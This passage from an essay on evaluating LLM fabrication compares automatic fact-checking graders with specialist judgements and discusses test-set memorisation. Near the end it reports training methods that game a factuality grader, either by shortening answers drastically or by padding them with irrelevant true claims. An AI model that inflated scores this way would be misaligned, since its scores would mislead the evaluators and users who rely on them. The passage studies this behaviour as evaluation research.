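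Training the method on some of the specialists' labels raised the 38% to 91% and lowered the 88% to 82%. Expert judgements can therefore be useful beyond the answers they were made for. But the method improved much less on answers that GPT-4 had written from memory, whose links often led to unrelated pages. Even after training, it recognised only 32% of the supported claims in those answers.

The second method searched Google for evidence and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each claim was true. It scored 0.92 out of 1 on claims that specialists thought correct and 0.12 on the rest, which included some they were unsure about. The overall score was as high as 0.84 only because most of the claims were correct. The method would have missed most of the false claims.

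A grader can also make the opposite mistake. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built CREATE, a test in which models connect two people or things through a chain of true relationships. In one answer, a model linked Rick McPhail, a real but obscure musician, to the German musician Thees Uhlmann. The grader, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, rejected the link because there was "no verifiable record of a musician named Rick McPhail".

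Wadhwa and colleagues checked 346 relationships by hand, using web search, and found 72 false ones. The grader caught 94% of these, or about 68. It also rejected about 62 true relationships, so almost half of its rejections were wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues name the grader's unfamiliarity with obscure subjects as one of the most common causes of these errors. The more rare facts a model gets right that the grader lacks, the more of its correct answers the grader will mistake for fabrications. GPT-5-mini was no better than this grader at identifying false relationships.

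Search reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) tested VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each against ten web search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, because it also rejects true claims when the search finds no support for them.

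Errors of that size can change the result completely. VeriScore accepted about 35% of the claims in one model's biographies. If the same error rates apply, the number of supported claims in every 100 would be:

0.97 × 35 + 0.35 × 65 ≈ 57

The model would seem mostly wrong even though most of its claims had support. The choice of sources matters too. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers.

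Neither Amatya and colleagues nor Wadhwa and colleagues tested the strongest graders available in late 2026. Those graders should recognise more obscure people than gpt-oss-120b does, and better access to sources also helps. HalluHard's grader, which can read full papers, agreed with human checkers on 88% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim. An older method that uses only search extracts agreed on 82%, and the two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. These judgements concerned published research, though, and access to full papers doesn't help check facts that no paper contains.

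A fairly cheap test could show whether a strong grader with search mistakes obscure facts for fabrications. Specialists could supply 100 true but rarely recorded facts from their fields and alter a detail in each to make 100 false ones. If the grader rejected many of the true facts, researchers would know not to count the claims it rejects as fabrications.

An imperfect grader can still save specialists time if it rarely misses a false claim. With the CREATE grader, a specialist could check only the 130 or so rejected relationships instead of all 346 and still find about 68 of the 72 false ones. The specialist should also check a sample of the accepted claims, because the grader may miss a larger share of false claims in another field. The 2023 method based on GPT-3.5 would not work for this because it accepted most of the false claims.

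### What still needs a specialist

The most important question is whether there is something to look up:

| Fabrication | Can someone find it without a specialist? |
|---|---|
| A paper that doesn't exist | Usually, since databases list most papers |
| A software package or function that doesn't exist | Usually, by looking it up or running the code |
| An invented quotation from a text that is online | Usually, by searching the text |
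| An invented finding attributed to a real paper | Often, if the grader can open the paper, but close cases need a specialist |
| An invented detail about an obscure person or event | Not reliably, because a failed search proves little |
| An invented practice or opinion in a field that rarely writes such things down | No |

The first three rows cover many of the fabrications specialists have reported since 2023, including Lin's invented article and the study Davis couldn't find. Lin's House testimony would have been harder for software to catch, because the hearing itself was real.

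Simple checks can also be hard to carry out. Courts, companies and hospitals hold many documents that no public database lists. Zhao and colleagues consider science the best case for automatic checking because it is so well indexed. They expect fabrications to be more common and harder to detect in government reports and clinical notes.

### How published questions lose their value

Norman and colleagues want test questions to be public so that anyone can check and reuse them. But developers train models on public text, so a model may answer a published question correctly only because the answer was in its training data. Suppose a model fabricates on 30 of 100 published questions, and its successor has memorised the answers to half of them. If the fabrications were spread evenly across both halves, the measured rate falls to 15%, even if the successor still fabricates on 30% of new questions.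 This weakens the argument that experts' answers can be shared at no loss. Many teams can test with the same answer, but it becomes less useful for testing a developer's models once that developer trains on it.

HalluHard is harder to memorise than a test with a fixed answer key, because its questions have long, open answers and its follow-up questions depend on what the model has just written. But a developer can still train a model to satisfy the grader.

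Amatya and colleagues trained the same small model with each of five published methods for making models more factual. One method made the model's answers so short that its biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 before training. That version still had the highest share of supported claims, 37% compared with the original model's 35%. Another method gave higher rewards to answers padded with true but irrelevant statements. In either case, a better score would not mean that users saw fewer fabrications in a useful answer.

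Keeping some questions private reveals memorisation, because a model that has learned the public ones will do worse on the private ones. Artificial Analysis found almost no difference on its own test, so the problem isn't inevitable. However, outsiders can't correct a faulty answer key for questions they can't see. Test makers could get most of the benefits of both public and private questions by replacing part of the private set each year and publishing the retired questions with their answers and the experts' reasons.
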